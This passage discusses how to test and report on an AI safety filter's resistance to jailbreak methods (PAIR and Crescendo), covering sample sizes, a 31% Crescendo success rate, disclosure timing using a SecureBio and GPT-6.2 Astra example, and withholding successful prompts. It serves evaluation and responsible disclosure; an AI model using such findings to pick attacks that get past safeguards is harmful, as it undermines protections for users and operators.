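A smaller version of the test could run PAIR and Crescendo on only 50 objectives. The margin of error on Crescendo's 31% would grow from about 6 points to 13, but the estimate would still be precise enough to show a severe weakness. The testers would have to calculate the per-objective worst case from those 50 alone, since the other objectives would have no PAIR or Crescendo results.

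Attackers can also learn from the specimen report that Crescendo is the method to try. If the guardrail is free to download, they could easily find this out themselves, so withholding the table would mostly keep buyers uninformed. If the filter is private and its operator suspends accounts, the table could save an attacker dozens of failed attempts, so the vendor has a better reason to delay publishing it.

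SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra gives an example of such a delay. SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6 and released the model on November 17. SecureBio published its summary on December 2, so readers learned about the weakness after OpenAI had repaired it.

A vendor that can't improve its Crescendo result within a few months should publish it anyway, because customers may need to add another defence or limit the length of conversations. The testers can keep the successful prompts private. Buyers don't need the prompts to compare products, but attackers could copy them, and developers could train on them, which would make the next test less informative.
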